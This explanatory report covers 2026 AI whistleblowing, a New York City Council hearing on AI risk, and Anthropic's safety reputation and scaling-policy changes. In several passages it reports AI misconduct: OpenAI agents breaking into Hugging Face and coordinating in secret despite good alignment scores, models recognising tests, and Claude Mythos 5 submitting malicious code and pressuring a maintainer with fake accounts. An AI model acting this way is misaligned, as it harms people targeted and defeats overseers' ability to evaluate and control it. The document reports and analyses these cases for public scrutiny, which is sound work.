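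The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and 22 groups wrote to the chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons tried a faster route by proposing nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Lobbying over the defence bill continued in October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the armed services committees of both chambers. Neither the original bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December 2026.

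Even if one of these bills passes, it may help legislators more than reporters. Grassley's office describes the bill as protecting disclosures to the federal government, including Congress, so an employee who took the same concern to a newspaper could still be at risk.

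## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the New York City Council hearing of 2026

Jacob Coxon, a little-known 27-year-old engineer, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and announced his departure in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI, agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Four weeks after resigning, Coxon testified before the full New York City Council.

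### Seven posts on X

Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI, his previous employer, nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He said the people building AI sincerely believed that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers toned this down for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

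Companies usually dispute a departing critic's claims, but Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, replied on X that "Jacob is correct here". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), notes that Amodei also published a plan to keep building AI.

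Some details changed as the story spread. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, while Coxon's ends around 2030, so Hubinger's figure does not quite support Coxon's date. But paddo's summary changed the period of Hubinger's estimate to "this decade", and the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gave no period. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, described Coxon as alarmed by what he saw in three years at "the lab". But Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, that Coxon had divided those years between two companies and spent only four months at Anthropic.

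### What changed in Congress

In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, published by Semafor on 10 September, Gold (2026) reported that some lawmakers "were jolted awake" by the warnings. Gold's sources said that a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

Coxon probably influenced that bill less than some readers thought. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites Gold's article for the claim that his resignation largely motivated the bill, but Gold wrote only that it was already being prepared. AI companies and campaign groups were giving congressional staff feedback on a draft about a day and a half after Coxon's first post, so the senators had almost certainly started work before he posted. Cruz also described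 the bill as dealing with biological and nuclear threats, whereas Coxon had warned about losing control of AI.

Other lawmakers responded to the warning more directly. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Representative Ted Lieu repeated his call for a "kill switch". Representative Ro Khanna proposed certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency.

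The day after Coxon's posts, OpenAI emailed congressional offices to urge them to pass safety legislation, LaCasse reports. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now" and that OpenAI intended to use it. A company that lobbies for a law while Congress is writing one may want safety rules, influence over their wording, or both.

By early December, none of the major federal proposals on advanced AI had become law, according to the policy publication Transformer. Coxon got lawmakers' attention quickly, but it is hard to identify a legislative decision he changed.

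### Why this warning spread

According to paddo, Coxon's posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's posts on leaving OpenAI in 2024, which would give Leike about 6 million. The number of views is not the number of people reached, though Fortune wrote that Coxon had reached more than 100 million "people" overnight.

Leike had also resigned from a leading company and criticised it on X, and he had jointly led its best-known safety team, so neither the form of the message nor the writer's rank can explain the difference. The experiment on state legislators also gives little reason to think the personal story alone explains it, since stories and fact sheets attracted about equal interest.

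Coxon's financial sacrifice doesn't explain the early attention either. The announcement already had more than 115 million views when Mills revealed that Coxon had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

Two other differences seem more important. First, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' computers that summer, so reporters could connect Coxon's warning to something that had already happened, whereas William Saunders's warning to senators in 2024 had been a prediction. Second, people still working at Anthropic, including its chief executive, agreed with Coxon. That made it hard to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee, and it gave reporters a new story each day.

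Within two days, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, had also warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The midterm elections were two months away, and both companies were preparing to go public, which gave politicians and business reporters further reasons to care. We can't tell from one case how much each of these contributed.

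Earlier documents had also been harder to use than Coxon's posts, which anyone could understand in a minute. To follow the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, a reader had to interpret a contested clause in OpenAI's safety framework. But the framework was much more useful to a reporter who wanted to know whether a company had broken a particular promise.

### What Coxon saw and what he predicted

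Coxon's statements in September and at the October hearing mix things he had observed with things he expected to happen.

| Statement | Observed or predicted | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and senior researchers fear AI more than they tell the press | Observed | Partly confirmed, since Hubinger then said so openly |
| Models know when someone is testing them | Observed | Testers with access to a model can look for signs of this |
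| AI writes most of the companies' code, and people "do not check it that carefully anymore" | Observed | The companies' records of code reviews would help, but they are private |
| He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors | Observed | An auditor could look for cases he missed |
| Companies under pressure to race will have to cut corners | Predicted | Only by watching what they do |
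| AI will soon be able to "hack anything" | Predicted | Partly, by testing each new model |
| Humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path | Predicted | Not in time to be useful |

Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety in this way. A reader who knew only his first post would probably miss this and assume that he had seen the company skip tests or ignore warnings. He told Mills that he was concerned about the future, when competition might lead companies to "skip steps in the oversight process".

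This is consistent with his charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Stanciuc points out that Coxon did not call the safety work at either company fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such powerful AI. Someone who holds that view can consider a company irresponsible even if it has kept every promise, so a reporter can't use his resignation as evidence that Anthropic broke one.

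The lost shares are good evidence that Coxon was sincere. Sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful, but Coxon told Mills he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which would rise if frightening warnings made AI companies more valuable, but profit seems an unlikely motive for someone who had just accused OpenAI of recklessness. But sincerity doesn't make him a good forecaster, and experience of training models gives him only some of the knowledge needed to predict how governments and companies will act.

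His claim about unchecked code may be the most useful to a regulator because it describes a current practice. A regulator could ask what share of AI-written code a person reviews before a company uses it. The accounts of his testimony don't include that figure or the name of the company he meant.

### A hearing before all 51 members

On 5 October the New York City Council held its first hearing of all 51 members since 2022. According to WNYC's *Artificial intelligence apocalypse alarms NYC Council*, the council decided to hold it because of the recent warnings about an AI apocalypse. Izaguirre (2026) adds in the Associated Press report *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that states and cities were acting partly because Congress had not and because President Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax".

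Julie Menin, the council's speaker, had introduced ten AI bills. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, describes several of them:

- The lead bill would stop businesses from selling or using an AI system in the city unless a third party had validated it, and would require a kill switch that a person operates.
- Another would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay.
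- A third would let New Yorkers sue when a company's weak safeguards lead to malicious use.
- A fourth would give city contractors 24 hours to report AI safety incidents.

Coxon testified voluntarily and in person. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, appeared remotely under subpoena. Izaguirre called the three "recently departed", but Kokotajlo had left OpenAI two and a half years earlier.

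OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff as witnesses, while Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in its models. Graham was therefore probably the best placed of the four to describe how tests work in practice.

Stan (2026) reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that SpaceXAI sent nobody despite a subpoena and that Menin planned to go to court. The company's absence shows that it was less willing than its competitors to answer the council, but not that its safety work was worse. It may have had a legal objection to the subpoena. It also avoided the exchange that embarrassed the companies that attended, which were the subject of McDonough's (2026) headline, *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing*.

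### Menin asks for a number

Menin asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied, "I don't know," and added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Dwyer said companies should not train a model without an "extremely strong case" that people could keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the percentage did not matter and said OpenAI's commitment to safety did.

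None of the four companies gave a figure, according to Stan. Individual researchers had been more willing to give one, but their figures were for different events:

| Who | What might happen | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | Over 10% |
| Turner | AI takes over | No date reported | Roughly one in three |
| Coxon | Humanity loses control of AI, which could end in extinction | No date reported | Over 50% |

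Hubinger and Coxon could agree completely and still give these answers, since losing control need not kill everyone and could happen after 2036. The computer scientist Sebastian Benthall had complained about this kind of vagueness a month earlier. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks a risk down as

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

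Hazard is how likely the dangerous event is, exposure is the value of the things it threatens, and vulnerability is how badly it would damage them. Benthall objects that "AI" is too vague to be a hazard and that nobody has said which outcomes count as similar to extinction. Menin's question is also vague, because it could mean how likely the worst case is or how bad it would be, and it gives no date.

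A precise answer would still have revealed little about a company's safety work, because the danger also depends on its competitors. A careful company might see a 1% chance that its own models will cause a catastrophe and a 15% chance that someone else's will. If the two risks are independent, its estimate of the total risk is 1 − (0.99 × 0.85), or about 16%. A complacent company that puts both risks at 1% would answer about 2%, so a councillor who trusted the company with the lower number would choose the complacent one.

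Nobody could check the answer either. A company that says 1% can't be proved wrong unless the catastrophe happens, and even then it could say it had been unlucky. A candid answer would also bring damaging headlines, as Hubinger's 10% had. Hubinger's admission in his September post that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was more useful, because it was about the company's own work and a legislator could ask about progress every year.

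Menin's question is defensible, however. Few AI companies have set a numerical limit on risk, and a legislator can fairly ask whether a company has tried to estimate the danger of its product. An answer would also let her ask, for example, who made the estimate and what result would lead the company to stop.

It is unfair to call the first half of Dwyer's answer "flippant". Nobody can yet give a firm numerical assurance about AI, so "I don't know" was probably more honest than a figure. But if even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable and OpenAI does not know the chance, it cannot know that the risk is acceptable. Dwyer then appealed to OpenAI's commitment to safety, which the councillors had no way to judge.

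The council could have asked better questions based on Dwyer's own standard. It could have asked OpenAI to provide the "extremely strong case" the company had made before training its latest model, say who had reviewed that case, and say whether the company had made such a case for the models that broke into Hugging Face in July. An auditor or a court could check each answer.

Jumaane Williams, the city's public advocate, asked the companies which guardrail they would resist most, according to his office's press release (NYC Public Advocate (2026)). The release explains that the question implied lawmakers should pursue that guardrail. An honest answer would reveal which rule a company expects to cost it most. But a shrewd witness could name a rule the company would accept, and an expensive rule doesn't always make people safer.

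Press accounts and the press release give only these two questions to the companies in full. In them, Menin asked about beliefs and Williams asked about regulation, and neither asked for documents, staff numbers or details of an incident. The two questions are not a fair sample of what councillors asked. *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, from the civic technology group BetaNYC, lists 106 speakers and 830 speaking turns in just over ten hours. Reporters picked out a confrontation, so duller questions about documents may have gone unreported.

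### What the former insiders added

Turner gave the most detailed account of a decision inside a company. He said he had tried to stop Google from signing a Pentagon contract that set no limits on "killer robots or mass spying". He sent 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, who by Turner's account "never finished evaluating it. Google signed while they waited." Gioino (2026) reported this testimony for Fortune in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*.

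Stan notes that Turner had already published the story in a July essay, so the hearing added it to an official record but did not reveal it. If Turner is right, Google put a commercial deadline ahead of an internal review, much as Saunders said had happened with OpenAI's product launches. But Turner's account is about how Google lets customers use its AI, and doesn't show whether Google tests its models properly. Even if the executives had finished reading his proposals, they might have rejected them. Izaguirre's report includes no specific response from Google to Turner, though Google may have given one.

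Kokotajlo focused mainly on the tests that companies use to show their models are safe. He said the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations". Yet they "formed a swarm and coordinated in secret", and OpenAI took days to find out. He warned that a company could think it had solved a problem when it had only applied "duct tape that will fall off later".

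The break-in and the delay had been public since the summer, and Kokotajlo was citing OpenAI's own disclosure. He had left the company long before the incident, so he had no inside knowledge of it. His contribution was to connect the good scores with the bad conduct. An outsider who reads in a system card that a model did well on alignment tests might take this as evidence that it will behave well in use. The Hugging Face incident is a stronger counterexample than any forecast because it has already happened.

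The agents could have scored well and then behaved badly for at least two reasons. They may have recognised the tests and behaved better during them, which would fit Coxon's description of models that know when someone is testing them. Or the tests may have examined one agent at a time and missed what many agents would do together. The first problem calls for tests that models can't recognise, and the second for tests of groups. Kokotajlo gave no scores in the reported testimony, so it is hard to judge how reassuring they should have been.

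Alignment tests still have some value despite one failure. OpenAI had recently shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in such tests. A bad score may be more informative than a good one, because a model can pass by hiding bad behaviour, while a company has little reason to invent a failure that would make it shelve a product.

OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their own models' break-ins, so Menin gave whistleblowers too much credit in this case when she said in a statement before the hearing that they were "why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI". The three witnesses were most useful for interpreting facts that were already public. The main exception is Coxon's remark about code, which still needs confirmation from a second source.

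The companies answered mostly in general terms. Their witnesses said that AI was already improving people's daily lives and that they were intensely focused on safety. Graham said that Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation" and had to "work relentlessly" on the science of reducing the risks. OpenAI and Anthropic had been more specific in the summer, when they paused some tests to add monitoring and safeguards. In September, Senator Josh Hawley had also asked for specifics in a letter to Sam Altman, with 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's response.

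### Complaints about the hearing's subject

Some campaigners thought the council was asking about the wrong dangers. In *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), a guide for people who wanted to testify, DSA Tech Action complained that Menin had given technology companies "the spotlight" on how to regulate themselves and had introduced weak bills. The group urged New Yorkers to talk about facial recognition, electricity bills and surveillance-based pricing. A lawyer for the Electronic Privacy Information Center likewise told the council to address harms already affecting residents (EPIC, 2026).

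The complaint about the spotlight is partly unfair, because more than 100 people spoke, including critics of the companies. But residents and city agencies can document a wrongful arrest or a higher electricity bill without access to a company's internal files. If a council spends its time with the companies discussing the chance of extinction, it has less time for claims it could check.

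## Anthropic's reputation as the safety-focused company

Anthropic has a stronger reputation for safety than any other leading AI company, and some critics think it has escaped scrutiny as a result. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka argues that Anthropic's senior staff "benefitted hugely" from the impression that the company's safety policy was binding, because it got people "off their back".

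If the reputation protects Anthropic, reporters and officials should criticise it less, or later, than they criticise competitors for similar conduct. That may have happened with a few small changes to its safety policy, but it did not happen in the biggest disputes of 2026.

### Where the reputation came from

According to Landymore's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point*, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they felt that OpenAI had gone astray. They made it a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. This structure gives directors some freedom to put safety first, but doesn't oblige them to run any particular test.

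In September 2023 Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, the first safety framework of its kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the policy's toughest promise, its commitment to pause, "perhaps the most notable aspect".

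The reputation also helps Anthropic hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which one it was. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". One company could plausibly improve others this way, but it also means that a careless company would gain a lot by acquiring the same reputation.

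Reporters often mention the reputation to criticise the company. Landymore's headline called the promise to pause "supposedly the whole point of the company", and Krishan mentioned Anthropic's first place in the AI Safety Index before turning to a missile strike on a school. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute had understood the policy to mean that if Anthropic could not control its models, it "would stop building them". Clear examples of officials praising the company's safety record are harder to find, and several officials who dealt with it in 2026 treated it as an opponent.

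### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they could be. It classified its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a limited ability to act on its own, and it would then need stricter security and safeguards.

Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not meet the safety requirements for those models' level. It also promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model.

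Anthropic said in a footnote that when it judged how much danger a model added, it would not treat competitors' models as part of the normal background, because a competitor's model posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." Williams and Freund found only one exception for competition, an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

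In CSET's terms, Anthropic had tied its own hands with a public commitment, but it had kept the right to rewrite the policy and did so several times.

### Edits that few people noticed

| Version | In force from | What Anthropic loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | It dropped the promise to define the ASL-4 tests in advance. It allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It also doubled the interval between tests to six months. |
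| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop "sophisticated insiders" from stealing a model. |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | It dropped the promise to pause. |

The second of these edits had the most awkward timing, coming about a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it treated as ASL-3. If Anthropic's security did not meet the old standard, it would have had to delay the model or change the text. Outsiders cannot tell whether that was why it made the edit. Anthropic (2026) describes the edit as minor in its public log of changes, but has not made clear how many employees count as sophisticated insiders.

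In the log, Anthropic is candid about small failures. In the October 2024 entry, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic discussed its dropped promise about ASL-4 in a marked-up copy of the policy but not in that entry, so a reader who relied on the log would have missed the change.

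Objections to these edits seem to have come mostly from specialist forums and newsletters. Anthropic's reputation may help explain why there were few elsewhere, since a reporter who trusts a company has less reason to compare two versions of its policy line by line. But it is hard to interest an editor in a footnote about which employees could steal a model, whichever company wrote it.

In the same month, Anthropic also applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model needed them, but could not rule that out. Anthropic said its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. A fair judgment of the company's conduct in May 2025 would consider both the looser definition and the early use of the safeguards.

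### Version 3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0, which replaced much of that policy in February 2026, has no such commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against theft by foreign governments moved to the industry recommendations.

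Two new kinds of document partly make up for the loss. One is a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic (2026) describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade itself on. The other is a risk report every three to six months, covering the overall danger from Anthropic's models and the company's reasons for going ahead.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high.
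- **Little government action.** The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, and this mostly hadn't happened.
- **Requirements it could not meet alone.** It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. Williams and Freund add that, according to the policy's defenders, a company that has to pause once it declares a model dangerous has a motive not to declare it dangerous.

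The argument about competition is serious, but competition was not new. Anthropic had considered it in 2023 and had said in the footnote that it would not excuse its own risks by pointing to other companies' models.

Critics complain mainly that people had relied on the promise. Mowshowitz quotes a comment in which Evan Hubinger, now head of alignment science at Anthropic, called the conditions for a pause "very clear" and accused a sceptic of not having read the policy. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Hubinger replies that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change.

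Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been more guarded, and Habryka exempts him from the charge. Karnofsky had ties to Anthropic well before he joined it. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he disclosed that he was married to the company's president.

The critics have the stronger argument here. A policy can't be both the company's most notable commitment, as Anthropic told the British government, and a draft that everybody should have expected it to withdraw. But few of them wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. Mowshowitz thinks it was more honest to drop the promise openly than to break it later. Williams and Freund disliked the new version of the policy at first and then came to like it more, though they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

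This time the change got plenty of attention. According to Mowshowitz, almost all mainstream coverage described Anthropic as abandoning or walking back its core safety promises. The Wall Street Journal's headline was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", and even the video game magazine PC Gamer covered the change. Anthropic's reputation probably made the story bigger, because a refusal to pause disappoints only people who expected the company to pause.

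### The threshold of November 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic reached one of the points at which the old policy would have mattered. Version 3 has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended prospectus for its planned public share sale, that it had met this threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner points out that the announcement is compatible with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic had written a day earlier that it did not think that particular model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

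A company can face lawsuits over a misleading prospectus, so this statement is better evidence than a blog post. But it is also good advertising, because investors like to hear that a company's progress is speeding up.

Under the 2025 version, the nearest equivalent threshold called for security that could stop foreign governments from stealing the model. If Anthropic could not provide that, it would have had to pause, use its exception for competitors or change the policy. Version 3.0 only required the company to pursue the relevant goals on its roadmap. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic has since reworded the threshold, and because the old policy applied it to particular models rather than to the company's general progress.

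On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company had voluntarily done part of what it had stopped promising to do. Holding back products costs money, especially just before a share sale, so the pause is a costlier signal than anything in the policy.

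But the original promise covered building more capable models as well as releasing them. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. The danger at this threshold comes largely from models that a company uses to build better ones, which it can do without releasing anything.

Anthropic received critical press coverage that month despite its reputation for safety. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the company's pace with Amodei's own calls to slow down. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish report, cited a Financial Times story about new safety fears just before the share sale and a statement from the Future of Life Institute condemning Anthropic for a "reckless race" towards self-improving AI. The institute had ranked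 Anthropic first in its safety index four months earlier.

### The Pentagon and the war in Iran

Anthropic's best-known refusal came in the same month as version 3. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's models, but the company would not allow them in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and it lost the contract. CNN's Hadas Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court later ordered the label removed, though a related case was still pending when Gold wrote.

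Few companies would give up a military contract and confront the Defense Department just for appearances. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise scathing about Anthropic's promises, gives the company credit for this and says he has more hope for stands an AI company takes now than for those it says it will take later.

The dispute may also have misled people about what Anthropic allows. Its two "red lines" don't rule out AI that helps soldiers choose targets. In March 2026 the Washington Post reported that Anthropic's technology may have played a part in a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed around 120 girls on the first day of the war. Krishan reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei about it, he said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

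His answer described the red lines accurately, and anyone who had read them closely could have predicted it. But someone who knew only that Anthropic had defied the Pentagon over weapons could easily have assumed that its models had no part in killing people. Sabina Nong, who gathered the evidence for the AI Safety Index, told Krishan that the red lines restrict kinds of use, not outcomes, so even a fatal mistake by the model would not cross them.

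Anthropic's reputation did not stop reporters from pursuing the story. The panel behind the index also criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", but still ranked it first. Its competitors were in a poor position to take advantage because, according to Krishan, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also once banned military uses and then dropped the bans between 2024 and 2026.

### Officials who were not persuaded

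In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Officials worried that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic called the action overblown and said it had no basis in technical facts. The department later relented. An October analysis in Lawfare dates the withdrawal to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July.

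At about the same time, the White House treated OpenAI more mildly, asking it to limit its newest model to approved partners. The difference might reflect weaker safeguards at Anthropic, stronger hacking abilities in its models or lingering anger over the Pentagon dispute, but the reason isn't clear from the public record. Anthropic had also drawn attention to the danger in April, when it announced that an earlier Mythos model was too good at finding security flaws to release publicly. According to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, Amodei later said that the company had held Mythos back for four months. A company that kept quiet about its model's abilities might have had less trouble with the Commerce Department.

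David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has used Anthropic's reputation for safety against it. In November, Amodei proposed a federal law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of development. Sacks responded by calling the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that Anthropic talks about danger to get rules that suit it.

This argument has some merit, because Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following Amodei's principles, and a law based on them would require more changes from competitors that had not. But a speed limit would most restrict the fastest companies, including Anthropic.

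A leaked draft bill gives a better idea of what Anthropic wanted from Congress. The press obtained it in October, after the company had given it to a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing", given how many state laws it would have overridden. He thought Anthropic was asking for too little regulation, while Sacks thought it was asking for too much.

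Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's lobbying in Washington, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language at lawmakers' request and left out some ideas because they were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied, because in his view a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it wants. OpenAI's paper for Brussels had raised a similar question about the gap between public and private requests, but that paper took nine months to become public, while Anthropic's draft took only weeks.

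### A deceptive model and six examiners

The most embarrassing evidence about an Anthropic model came from a widely covered test in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and removed its usual safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

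AISI then replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. A model can evidently answer an ethical question correctly and still act unethically, so a company's report of good answers is weak evidence of good behaviour.

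Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have improved or learned to recognise tests. In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

AISI could report all this because it had access to the model and a duty to the public. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six staff members of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access much like an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

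This is close to having a health inspector who can give a restaurant a bad mark. It goes well beyond version 3.0 of the policy, which required Anthropic to get an outside review of a risk report only if the model was extremely capable and the company had heavily redacted the report.

But Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners. The two have also worked together for years. METR, then called ARC Evals, gave "substantial advice" on the 2023 policy, and it reviewed a trial risk report for Anthropic (2025). METR has since shown some independence. By late October, it had questioned the method of a risk report. Even so, the arrangement will be easier to judge from METR's first critical finding inside the company than from the contract.

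In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR, and kept the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays. Amodei would probably count this as an example of the race to the top. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique of the company, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But in September OpenAI had also signed the White House accord, which called for independent outside evaluators, so it might have made these agreements without Anthropic's example.

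### Halo, conduct or disclosure

Suppose that Anthropic does get gentler treatment than its competitors. There are at least three possible reasons, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| **Halo effect:** a good general impression makes people judge particular acts kindly | Anthropic gets gentler coverage than a competitor for the same act, even when both have published the same amount about it. |
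| **Better conduct:** the company does fewer things that deserve criticism | The difference disappears when the comparison covers only similar acts. |
| **More disclosure:** the company publishes more, so reporters have less to suspect | The difference disappears when both companies have published the same amount. |

A researcher could compare how the press covered the weakened promises to pause, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all made similar changes. For each change, the researcher could count the stories published in the first two weeks and record whether the headline described a retreat and whether the reporter quoted an outside critic. The best pair to compare is probably OpenAI's change of April 2025 and Anthropic's of February 2026, since both companies publicly explained their decisions. The researcher would have to allow for the fame of Anthropic's promise, which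 made dropping it bigger news.

Nobody appears to have done this. The limited evidence doesn't suggest that Anthropic's reputation for safety earns it much more favorable coverage in the general press. Carma found sentiment towards Anthropic not much more positive than towards its competitors, and the coverage of version 3 was harsh.

Two of Anthropic's own changes offer another comparison, since its reputation was roughly the same both times. Few people outside specialist circles noticed the edit of May 2025, while the change of February 2026 made headlines. The second change was much larger, but Anthropic had also announced it in a long post that gave its reasons. This suggests that coverage depends heavily on how easy a change is to see. If so, reporters would probably also miss a change that a company with a poor reputation made in a footnote.

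The case for a halo is stronger among people who follow AI safety closely. Habryka complained that employees could use the policy to answer criticism of their work in conversations within that community. The AI Safety Index might be another example, since its experts raised the grade of Anthropic's framework after the company dropped its promise to pause. But experts may sincerely think that more openness is worth losing a promise few expected the company to keep.

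More disclosure can also bring more criticism. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists ways its own conclusions could be wrong, for instance if the company's models have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. Reporters could quote the list as candour or as an admission, depending on their view of the company. Anthropic's roadmap is easier to praise. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished one goal, an automated way of attacking its own safeguards, almost three months early, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

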